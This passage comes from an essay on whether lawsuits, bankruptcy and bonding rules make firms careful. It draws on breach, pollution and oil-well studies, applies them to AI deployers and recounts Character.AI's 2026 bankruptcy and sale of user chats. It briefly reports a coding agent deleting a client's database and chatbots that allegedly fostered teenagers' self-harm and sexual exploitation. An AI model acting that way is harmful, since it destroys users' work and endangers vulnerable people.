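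These findings are compatible because most breaches are small accidents that are soon forgotten, so the average effect across all of them is near zero. Kamiya and colleagues studied a minority of breaches, attacks that gave customers a reason to be angry, and in those cases firms did cut the chief executive's pay. But losing 1% of its value does not bring a company close to ruin. Even Equifax, the credit bureau that exposed the records of 147 million people in 2017, survived comfortably. Its shares fell by about a third in a week but recovered within about two years, and its settlement with American regulators and consumers cost at least $575 million.

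### What it costs everyone else

The firm's loss would be a fair measure of discipline if it were close to the total harm. Acquisti and colleagues warned that it might not be, and described the harm to consumers that the firm's loss leaves out as an externality that the firm's own incentives do not correct.

That cost is large, but nobody knows how much of it began with company breaches. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about 24 million Americans were victims of identity theft in 2021 and lost $16.4 billion, though this includes every misuse of an existing bank card. In one group of self-reported victims that Acquisti and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the thieves were strangers, which suggests that relatives and acquaintances are as much a source of the problem as hackers.

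For most victims the damage is also modest. *Financial Consequences of Identity Theft* (Blascak, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) followed the credit records of victims who had placed long-term fraud alerts on their files. The immediate effects were typically negative, small and short-lived. Afterwards many victims had better credit scores than before, apparently because the fraud had made them check their records and correct mistakes. Credit records don't capture the worry or the hours on the telephone, and averages hide the few victims who fared much worse, but these findings are a reason not to assume that every exposed record leads to disaster.

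Mikhed and Vogan measured a different harm, the trouble people take to protect themselves. *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (2018) uses a natural experiment from 2012, when hackers copied the tax records of several million people from South Carolina's revenue department. A large share of the people affected signed up for fraud protection immediately. People who had seen the news but whose records were held elsewhere did almost nothing.

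This matters for market discipline because victims bear the cost of protection unless someone else pays it, as taxpayers did in South Carolina. Also, if news of a breach does not prompt people whose own data is safe to act, it will not make many of them avoid careless companies in general. The South Carolina case is also extreme because taxpayers could not switch to another revenue department.

Some of the loss does come back to careless firms through banks, which usually refund customers for fraudulent card payments and have the lawyers to pursue the firms for the money. After a breach at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, banks brought claims of about $13 million, according to Acquisti and colleagues. Banks can trace fraud to a particular firm because they see thousands of stolen cards at once and can look for the one shop where all of them were recently used. Someone whose Social Security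 number was used to open a fraudulent loan has only one case, so they can't make that comparison.

### Why victims cannot trace the fraud

American lenders use Social Security numbers to check borrowers' identities. A person's number may be in the files of an employer, a hospital, several banks and companies the person has never heard of. The number rarely changes, so a thief may keep a stolen copy for years or combine it with an address from another theft. In government surveys, most victims of identity theft say they do not know how the thief got their information.

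Investigators also have trouble tracing harm to a particular breach. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 24 of the largest breaches reported over five and a half years. It found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three of them and of new fraudulent accounts after one. For 18 it found no clear evidence either way. Some of those 18 may have hurt nobody, and others may have caused harm that no one could trace to the breach.

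A little arithmetic shows why this defeats lawsuits. In most civil cases the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Let r₀ be the yearly chance of fraud without the breach and r₁ the chance with it. If statistics are the only evidence, the probability that a particular victim's fraud came from the breach is

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

which is more than half only if the breach more than doubles the risk. Say a company exposes a million people, and their yearly risk of fraud goes up from 4% to 6%. There are 60,000 frauds, of which the breach caused 20,000. Each of the 60,000 victims can show a probability of one in three, so each of them loses in court. At $500 a fraud, the company has done $10 million of harm and owes nothing for it.

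If the risk had gone up to 9%, the probability that the breach caused a given victim's harm would be 56%. All 90,000 victims could win, including the 40,000 harmed by someone else, and the company would owe $45 million for $25 million of harm. So the rule can make a firm pay too much as well as too little. But a breach that more than doubles the risk must be unusual when criminals already have so many people's data, and each new theft makes it harder to trace harm to the next one.

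Judges do not always insist on this standard. In 2012 a federal appeals court let two people sue the health insurer AvMed after someone stole laptops holding their details. Thieves had used the same kind of information within about a year, and the two had been careful with it themselves. Companies also settle large cases to avoid the risk of a trial. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people cannot claim damages in federal court for the risk of future harm alone, which is all that most breach victims can show at first.

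Making breaches public helps somewhat. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they passed disclosure laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That is a real gain for a cheap rule, but most of the identity theft remains.

The missing link also changes what Shavell's model implies about bankruptcy. When only half the victims sued, the dosing company needed twice the assets before it would buy its tests. If fewer than a quarter of accidents led to a lawsuit, no amount of assets would be enough, because the company would expect to pay less than $25 million for each $100 million accident, too little to make the tests worth buying. Requiring such a firm to hold more assets or buy insurance would not make it more careful.

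### Two firms that a breach did end

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA), a company in New York State, collected unpaid bills for medical laboratories. From August 2018 to March 2019, hackers had access to its records on about 21 million patients, including some Social Security numbers and card details. Banks noticed fraud on cards that patients had used to pay AMCA. State attorneys general later said that the company had failed to detect the intrusion despite the banks' warnings.

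The breach became widely known in early June 2019, and AMCA filed for Chapter 11 on June 17. Its biggest clients, including the laboratory companies Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, had stopped sending it work. It had spent about $3.8 million mailing more than 7 million notices to patients, including $2.5 million borrowed from its owner. Its bankruptcy filing listed assets of no more than $10 million, less than 50 cents for each affected patient. Attorneys general from 41 states settled with AMCA for $21 million in 2021 but suspended the payment because the company could not afford it.

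Believers in market discipline can cite AMCA, a careless firm that lost its customers within weeks and went out of business. But those customers were laboratories with reputations to protect and contracts they could cancel. The patients had no such contracts and could collect almost nothing from AMCA, so many sued Quest and LabCorp instead.

National Public Data was a smaller company with a much bigger breach. It was the trading name of Jerico Pictures, a Florida company that one man ran from home, and it sold background checks based on personal records gathered from many sources. In 2024 criminals put a collection of its files online. The privacy company Atlas counted about 272 million different Social Security numbers in them, many belonging to people who had died, but National Public Data told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 1.3 million people.

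The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2024 and put its assets at between $25,000 and $75,000. They included about $33,000 in a bank account, some old computers and web addresses it valued at $25 each. Even $75,000 came to less than a thirtieth of a cent for each Social Security number. Postage for one letter per number would have cost about $200 million. The company closed its website that December, but criminals still had the files.

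This is close to the extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof company because its owner had almost nothing at stake, whereas AMCA at least had contracts worth keeping.

Bankruptcies like these are rare, and the breach is not always the main cause. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy about a year and a half after disclosing a breach, but it had been losing money for years.

### The claim that 60% of small firms close

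Articles and sales pitches about computer security often say that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. If that were true, failure would be a severe punishment for carelessness among small firms, and the studies of listed companies would have missed it.

People usually credit the figure to the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit, but the Alliance has said the figure did not come from its research. Members of Congress were quoting the number by 2013, and since then writers have mostly cited one another. No one seems to have produced a survey or a count of closed businesses to support it.

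The claim that 60% of businesses close within six months of a cyberattack is also inconsistent with business closure rates. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses said they had experienced a cyber breach or attack in the past year. If 60% of them had closed within six months, about a quarter of all British businesses would close every year from this cause alone (0.43 × 0.60 ≈ 0.26). Only about a tenth close each year for any reason. Most of the attacks in the survey were fraudulent emails, so the claim could still be true of serious attacks, but it comes with neither a definition of "serious" nor supporting data.

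Attacks do put some small and medium-sized firms out of business. The British haulage group KNP collapsed in 2023, a few months after criminals locked its computers, and about 700 people lost their jobs. No one knows how often this happens. The closest thing to an estimate is Romanosky's typical cost of under $200,000, which would barely affect a large company but might bankrupt a business with ten employees.

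### AI harms that resemble crashes, and AI harms that resemble breaches

AI systems can cause harms like those of a plane crash and harms like those of a data breach. When a plane crashes, the public knows that something went wrong, when it happened and which airline was involved, and many of the victims were the airline's customers. People whose data is exposed in a breach may not know it, and they often have no dealings with the firm.

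| Harm | Who suffers it | Can they tell what caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a client's database | Customer | Yes, within hours |
| A self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian | Stranger | Yes, usually with video |
| A chatbot encourages a user's self-harm | Customer | Often, if the messages survive |
| A hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant | Stranger | Seldom |
| An AI agent leaks personal records | Customer or stranger | Seldom |
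| A fraudster uses a cloned voice | Stranger | The fraud, yes; the tool, almost never |

PocketOS's lost database belongs with the crashes, since its founder soon knew the cause. The pedestrian case is mixed because the cause is obvious but the pedestrian was not a customer. Going by the pollution studies, most of the company's loss in such a case will come from courts and regulators. That is roughly what happened to Cruise, which lost its license before passengers could stop using it.

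Rejected job applicants are in the same position as breach victims, or a worse one. A person who applies to forty companies and hears nothing back cannot tell which rejections, if any, a faulty system caused. The employer may never find out either, because it does not see how the people it turned away would have performed.

Patients who bleed after bad dosing advice know they are hurt, as crash victims do, but the advice may not be the cause. People who take blood thinners sometimes bleed even when their doctors do everything right. Suppose 3% of patients have a serious bleed in an ordinary year and the faulty system raises this to 5%. The probability that the system caused any one patient's bleed is 40%, so on statistics alone every patient would lose in court, as the victims of the breach would.

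Anyone who could see all the records together would still notice the fault. Among 10,000 patients there would be about 500 serious bleeds instead of 300, a difference far too large to be chance. Banks trace stolen cards in the same way. A health regulator could do it for dosing systems if clinics had to report injuries and name the software they used. It could then order a repair or fine the company without deciding which 200 patients the system had hurt.

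Records of individual decisions would help the patients themselves. If the dosing service logged every recommendation, a patient could show that it had advised three times the normal dose on the day before the bleed, and would no longer need the statistics. Unless the law requires a log, the company decides whether to keep one, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to.

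## Whether limited liability makes firms more harmful

Shavell predicted that companies take less care when their owners have less to lose. Comparing rich companies with poor ones cannot test this, because the two differ in too many other ways. A small oil producer may spill more than a large one simply because its wells are older. Economists look instead for a natural experiment, in which something outside the firms' control, such as a court ruling, changes what some of them stand to lose and leaves similar firms alone. They then calculate

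effect = (change at the affected firms) − (change at the other firms)

If pollution falls by 2% at the affected plants and by 8% at other plants, the estimated effect is an increase of about 6%. This assumes that the affected plants would otherwise have improved as much as the rest. Researchers can't prove this, so they devote much of their work in these studies to showing that it is plausible.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

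LoPucki worried about owners who put a dangerous business in one company and the money in another. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made that arrangement safer for some owners. The Superfund law of 1980 lets the federal government make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay for its cleanup, which costs $43 million on average. If a subsidiary operated the site and could not pay, the government would try to collect from its parent company. Before the ruling, courts in some regions allowed this if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere allowed it only in cases of abuse, such as fraud, that would justify piercing the veil of any company.

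In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent could now supervise a subsidiary in the normal ways, such as by appointing its directors and approving its budgets, without becoming liable for its pollution. It would be liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form. This protection was new for parents with plants in places that had used broad tests, such as California, but not for those with plants in places that already used narrow ones, such as Texas.

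Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003. They used the annual reports that many American factories must file on how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main comparison was between plants with the same parent, so a company's general attitude to pollution cannot explain the result.

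They estimated that the newly protected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground after the ruling, the kind of pollution that Superfund cleans up. Where the parent was a listed company, the increase was about 17%. The increase was no smaller for chemicals known to harm people than for other chemicals.

Several checks support the link to the ruling. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. The two groups of plants followed similar trends until 1998 and then diverged. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely covered, did not change measurably. The result also held when Akey and Appel left out any one region or looked only at neighboring states on either side of a legal boundary.

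Production and employment at the plants did not change measurably, but the plants cut back on prevention. They became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their equipment or processes to reduce waste, though they kept up cheaper measures such as better record-keeping. Investors apparently saw the value of the ruling before it was issued. In the days after the Court heard arguments, shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose about 1% more than shares in other parents.

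### How solid the 5% to 9% is

The estimate has a statistical weakness. Nearly 85% of the entries in the data are zeros, because most plants put none of a given chemical into the ground. Akey and Appel used logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. Because zero has no logarithm, they first added one pound to every figure, as many economists do. An increase from zero pounds to one therefore counts the same as an increase from 10,000 pounds to 20,000.

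Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the simplest of Akey and Appel's regressions using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything to the data. The estimated effect changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%. The new estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so it does not show that the ruling reduced pollution. It does mean that the 5% to 9% increase depends on a questionable choice of method. The problem is common. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalyzed 46 papers that used similar methods and found that modest changes altered the statistical significance of 14% to 37% of the main estimates.

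The finding on prevention does not have this weakness, because it measures only whether a plant modified its process and so needs no logarithm. The same is true of the finding on whether a plant polluted the ground at all. Ground pollution became about 3 percentage points more likely at plants with listed parents, although the increase across all plants was too uncertain to rely on. The ruling probably made some companies less careful, but 5% to 9% is not a reliable estimate of how much harm limited liability adds.

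*Bestfoods* was also a small change. The owners of ordinary companies had limited liability before and after the ruling, and the government kept its power to inspect working plants and order cleanups. The study therefore measures the effect of giving more protection to companies that already had some.

### Making Texas oil producers pay in advance

Texas, by contrast, made bankruptcy less useful for avoiding liability. An oil well that has run dry needs plugging, or salt water and oil can leak into the groundwater. The producer has to pay for the plugging just when the well stops earning money, and a producer with no other assets can walk away. Most Texas producers were small. In the years before the rule changed, four-fifths of them took in less than about $1 million a year, and a fifth took in less than $27,000.

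In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Typically, a company called a surety promises to pay the state if the producer does not clean up, and the producer pays the surety a yearly premium. Texas Statutes set the bonds at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. A producer with 99 wells therefore posts about $500 a well, far less than it usually costs to plug one. But according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the premium depended on the producer's safety record and on whether it could pay for environmental damage.

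Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule took effect for each producer at its yearly license renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission, the state's regulator, had assigned the renewal months and producers could not change them, so in any given month during that year, some producers needed a bond and otherwise similar ones did not yet.

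Many of the smallest left the business. Boomhower calculated the share of producers of each size that left in each year from March to February:

| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year of the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

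The low figures in the last column suggest that some of the producers that left would have done so within a few years anyway. According to the American Economic Association's summary, those that left were the small producers with the worst environmental records. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Those that stayed also produced less, with output falling by about 5% among the smallest 80% of producers.

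Producers that quit abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about 3 after it. Adjusted for producer size, the rate of abandonment fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%, and the improvement came from small producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on abandoned wells and departures is strong. Neighboring Louisiana, which had no such rule, did not see the same changes, and the other rules the Railroad Commission introduced around then were mostly procedural. The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual producers. The estimate instead compares the whole state before and after June 2001, when the law had passed but no one yet needed a bond. With Louisiana as the comparison, the estimated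 fall in blowouts is 51% instead of 69%.

The argument that failure disciplines careless firms assumes that a firm does damage, loses money and then leaves the market. In Texas, producers left because a law required them to pay for damage in advance. Their exit removed careless firms and reduced harm, but only because the law tied a producer's costs to its carelessness while its wells were still pumping.

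### Moving the danger to smaller firms

Making large companies pay for accidents gives them a reason to leave dangerous work to smaller companies that cannot pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this effect across the US economy by comparing industries where many workers were exposed to cancer-causing substances with industries where few were. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

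That number is probably too high. Small business changed in many ways over the period, including through the growth of services and contracting out, and some of those changes may have been greater in hazardous industries for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies but did not observe whether any company handed over its dangerous work. Later research also suggests that evasion is incomplete. In a 2002 study, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability for polluters was associated with fewer environmental accidents, which would be surprising if companies had moved the same work to firms that could not pay.

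Oil wells provide a more direct test, because regulators record who operates each one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states as companies sold them. Wells that earned little were more likely to be sold, especially to companies with lower revenue. After the sale, they produced about as much as similar unsold wells but were less likely to be plugged. The lower rate of plugging suggests that cheaper operation is not the only reason for the sales, although a small company may be better at running an old well cheaply, and the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026) notes that the sales may save some costs.

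This may be why the improvement in Texas did not last. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 orphan wells, meaning wells whose operator is bankrupt or no longer exists. At least eight had burst with salt water since October 2024, costing the state millions of dollars. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, up 37% in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch. A campaigner for stricter rules told the outlet that the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies was to blame. Bonds of $500 a well can screen out the worst producers, but they are too small to pay for cleaning up many wells once a producer has failed.

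### Claims that outlive a bankruptcy

Limited liability protects shareholders, while a discharge in bankruptcy protects the company. If discharge also makes companies careless, then limiting it should make them pollute less. A federal court in Illinois limited it in 2008, when it ruled that the government could still make Apex Oil clean up contaminated groundwater despite the company's bankruptcy in the 1980s. The court reasoned that bankruptcy discharges only debts that could be collected in money, and the law the government was using let it demand a cleanup but not money. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009.

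The ruling covered only certain pollutants, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that pollution fell at near-bankrupt companies that released those pollutants. Their bonds also lost value, and banks charged them more for loans. This is probably because a cleanup duty that survives bankruptcy uses up money that lenders would otherwise recover, so lenders press the company to pollute less. Michael Ohlrogge studied the same ruling and also found that it reduced toxic releases.

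Companies seem to have polluted more after *Bestfoods*, when a court reduced their liability, and less in this case, when a court increased it. Together, the two studies are better evidence that liability affects pollution than either is alone. These results also give some support to Buccola and Macey's idea that claims should follow a failed company's assets, since lenders who expect to lose money over a borrower's carelessness can act beforehand to limit it.

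In practice, cleanup duties do not always survive bankruptcy. More than 350 North American oil and gas companies went bankrupt between 2015 and September 2019, and *An “inescapable obligation”*, a University of Texas thesis, found that the laws requiring them to plug their wells frequently lost their force in bankruptcy. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, stresses that these duties can still reduce what secured lenders recover. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer at Haynes Boone (2026), said, "If the money is gone, the money is gone." The thesis and IEEFA can therefore both be right, because a duty that outranks the bank's loan is worth little if the company has nothing left.

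### What firms do as failure approaches

A company goes through a period of financial trouble before it goes bankrupt. The threat of failure works as intended if the company becomes more careful during that period, but if it becomes less careful, market discipline makes it more dangerous before putting it out of business.

Shavell's model points to the second answer. The threshold for testing was $25 million under strict liability, so a dosing company with $30 million would test its system but would stop if it lost $10 million. It would stop even if the loss had nothing to do with safety, such as when an investor pulls out or a rival cuts its prices.

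Most of the evidence agrees. Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents, most clearly among the smaller ones. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that workers suffered more injuries at companies with more debt and at companies whose cash flow had dropped, and fewer when extra cash came in. In the *Bestfoods* study, pollution rose about three times as much at the parents closest to financial distress as at the others. The newly protected subsidiaries also became more likely to have poor credit scores, although Akey and Appel found no clear increase in closures. They warn that the companies in these comparisons also differed in other ways.

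The pattern also holds under a different statistical method in at least one case. Xu and Kim (2022) found that factories released more toxic waste when their owners had trouble borrowing. Cohn and colleagues also reran that study with Poisson regression and found a larger effect than the original had.

Some studies seem to contradict this. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) looked at companies that suddenly faced the risk of enormous lawsuits because the government had newly identified a chemical their workers handled as a cause of cancer. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with steady income, especially if their own finances were weak. A theory of reckless owners would instead predict that they would gamble or pay out their money before victims could sue. Shareholders disliked the purchases, and share prices fell when companies announced them. Gormley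 and Matsa concluded that managers were mainly protecting themselves, since a manager has one job and cannot spread the risk as an investor can. The purchases may have helped injured workers by leaving more money to sue for, but they did not make the workplaces safer.

Gilje (2016) found that oil companies drilled fewer risky exploratory wells as they approached financial distress. But exploratory drilling risks the company's own money, whereas skipping an inspection mostly risks someone else's health. A manager short of cash may well cut back on both drilling and inspections, which would explain why companies in trouble can look cautious to their banks while their injury rates rise.

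Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied private equity buyouts, in which investors take over a company largely with borrowed money, and found that injury rates fell even though debt rose. The new owners may have been freer to spend on safety because they no longer had to please the stock market every quarter. They also choose companies that can handle the debt. So debt alone does not make a company dangerous, though a company may become dangerous when it can no longer pay its bills.

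Bankruptcy may reduce some of the risks that financial distress creates. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines' service got worse during financial distress and improved after they filed for bankruptcy. They measured delays and lost baggage, not accidents, but a company that has stopped paying its old debts has more cash for maintenance. The most dangerous time may therefore be the months before a filing, when neither a court nor a financially sound owner is supervising the company. An AI company running out of money could operate during those months without the engineers who used to check its system.

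### Which AI deployers resemble a small oil producer

The dosing company is much like a Texas producer with ten wells, because it could not pay for the damage it can do, and that damage may appear years after the revenue. The same is true of many small companies that rent a model and sell hiring software, therapy chatbots or agents that act on a customer's accounts. If the Texas results carry over, requiring such companies to show in advance that they can pay for the damage would drive some of them out, and those that left would tend to be the careless ones.

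Hospital chains, banks and car manufacturers that deploy AI are more like the large oil companies, which the Texas rule hardly affected, because they have enough to lose that a lawsuit matters. But *Bestfoods* is a reason not to count a corporate group's total wealth, because the plants whose prevention and pollution changed most after the ruling belonged to listed companies. A bank that runs its AI lending service through a thinly funded subsidiary has only the subsidiary's money at stake in a lawsuit over that service. Even a wealthy company has less reason to prevent harm that victims cannot trace. Shapira and Zingales (2017) examined DuPont's internal documents on a toxic substance used to make Teflon, and concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for the chemical company, which was rich but thought it had a good chance of never being caught.

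Some differences make AI a harder case. An oil producer has to follow Texas rules to keep pumping from its Texas wells, but a software company can reopen in another state under another name, and its customers may not notice. Regulators knew what a leaking well does to groundwater and what plugging it costs, which let sureties set a price. No one has comparable figures for a faulty hiring system. Moving oil production to larger companies had few safety disadvantages, but moving AI customers from many small deployers to a few large ones could leave more of them dependent on the same system.

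### What comparable data would look like

No study of AI deployers matches the ones on factories and oil wells, and the main obstacle is a lack of records.

| What the economists had | The equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Pounds of each chemical released, by plant and year | Harmful errors of each type, by system and year |
| Number of drilling rigs at work | Number of decisions made or tasks performed |
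| The parent company of each plant | The deployer, its owner and its model provider |
| Credit scores | Assets, debts and insurance |
| Changes to equipment that reduce waste | Tests, monitoring and staff assigned to checking |

Self-driving cars come closest to having the data needed to calculate a rate of harm. In 2021 the federal road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and California has collected figures on the miles test vehicles drive. Collections of AI incidents in other fields rely largely on news reports. They cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many systems ran without incident, and a rise in the count may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

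The European Union's new product liability rules may soon provide the legal change that such a study needs, because some countries are late in adopting them and otherwise similar companies will face different rules for a time. A researcher could compare deployers in Hungary, which was ready early, with deployers in Austria, which was not. Companies that sell the same software in both countries would weaken the comparison, because they will probably not test it more carefully just for Hungary.

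A similar study of AI deployers would need to count something more frequent than disasters. Suppose two countries each had 500 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and weaker liability in one country then increased its accidents by 10%. That country would average 5.5 accidents a year and the other 5. Telling that difference from chance would take about 800 accidents in each country, or 160 years of data. Akey and Appel could look for a small effect because factories report their pollution every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For AI, the nearest substitute would be the small errors and near misses in deployers' logs, if researchers could see them.

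## What happens to the product and the victims after a firm fails

On October 12, 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI filed for Chapter 11. Families had sued it over teenagers' deaths and self-harm, regulators were investigating it, and it was running out of money. It looks like the kind of careless firm that market discipline is supposed to remove, but seven weeks after filing it chose a buyer that plans to keep its app running.

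Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or people the users invent. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that her complaint alleged a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She later discovered that the company's chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months.

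Fortune (2026) reported that the families' lawyers also blamed Google, arguing that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. Character.AI and Google settled several of the suits in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so outsiders do not know how much each company paid. The split could matter to a family because anyone still waiting for Character.AI's share on October 12 would have become one of its unsecured creditors, while Google could easily pay in full.

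In November 2025, while still in business, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is the best evidence in the case that outside pressure made the product safer. The restriction may not have worked well, since children could get around it by entering a false birthdate, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

### Where Google's money went

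In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to Character.AI's models. According to *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024), Character.AI's founders and about 30 researchers went to work for Google. Character.AI soon gave up building its own large models because of the cost.

Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and gave ownership to its employees, EM360Tech reported. Its leaders told staff that investors would get about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the 2023 price, according to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. The 2023 price valued the company at $1 billion, so buying every share at the new price would have cost about $2.5 billion. Employees may have kept some shares, but most of Google's money probably left the company. If Character.AI had kept 5%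 of it, the $135 million would have covered at least 15 months of losses at the company's 2026 rate.

Garcia sued two months after the deal. By then, the investors who had funded the app's early growth had arranged to sell at a large profit, and the employees who took over the company owned it when it failed. In Shavell's model, the owners who decide how much care to take are the same people who later lose the assets, but at Character.AI many of them were different people.

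### A business that lost money anyway

Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relied on 404 Media's account of a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. From January to August 2026, computing costs averaged $7 million a month, and salaries and benefits another $2.5 million. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

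Adams blamed Character.ai's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company also told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

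The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that markets punish unsafe AI. A company that spent $7 million a month on computing and earned $5 million would have failed even if its chatbot had never hurt anyone, and a more dangerous company could have survived with richer backers. The lawsuits may have frightened off investors, and the limits on teenagers' chats may have reduced revenue, but nobody can separate those effects from the ordinary losses. A rival's managers could reasonably conclude that they need cheaper computing rather than better protection for children.

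### The auction

*A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Disney hired Character.AI's previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and many of its technical staff in September 2026. Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had ordered Character.AI to stop using Disney characters.

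The first known bidder for the app itself was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. Its backers registered it in Delaware on November 13, the day before Character.AI selected it (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The judge would approve the opening bid only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

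Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the whole bid, including other consideration, at more than $32 million. The buyer would get the brand, the app and the AI models. Together the two sales would bring in about $52 million, roughly 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

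Both sales need the bankruptcy court's approval. The hearing was scheduled for December 3 and 4, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but it moved to December 7 and 8, so the outcome was still undecided in early December. Character.AI wants to sell free and clear of existing claims, which would generally mean that people the chatbots hurt before the sale could seek compensation from the proceeds but not from the new owner.

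### What the states objected to

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. The standard contract Character.AI filed in November contained none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules.

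By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the terms of the Character.AI sale. The sale included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with chatbots posing as therapists. The proposed terms would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The states also argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to break their consumer protection laws, and that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures it had not disclosed to the court.

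The states seem to have won a concession. Character.AI announced on December 2 that accounts of users under 18 and the associated data would not go to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, saying that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep using it. But the account of a child who signed up with a false birthdate may look like an adult's. The statement also did not mention chats that people now over 18 wrote as children.

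Even if the chats are withheld, the models may still contain information learned from them. Character.AI has acknowledged training its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that people can sometimes recover personal information from a model after its owner has deleted the training data. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data it had collected from children through a diet app and any models built with that data. The states cited orders of this kind in their objection, and Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has established how Character.AI built its models.

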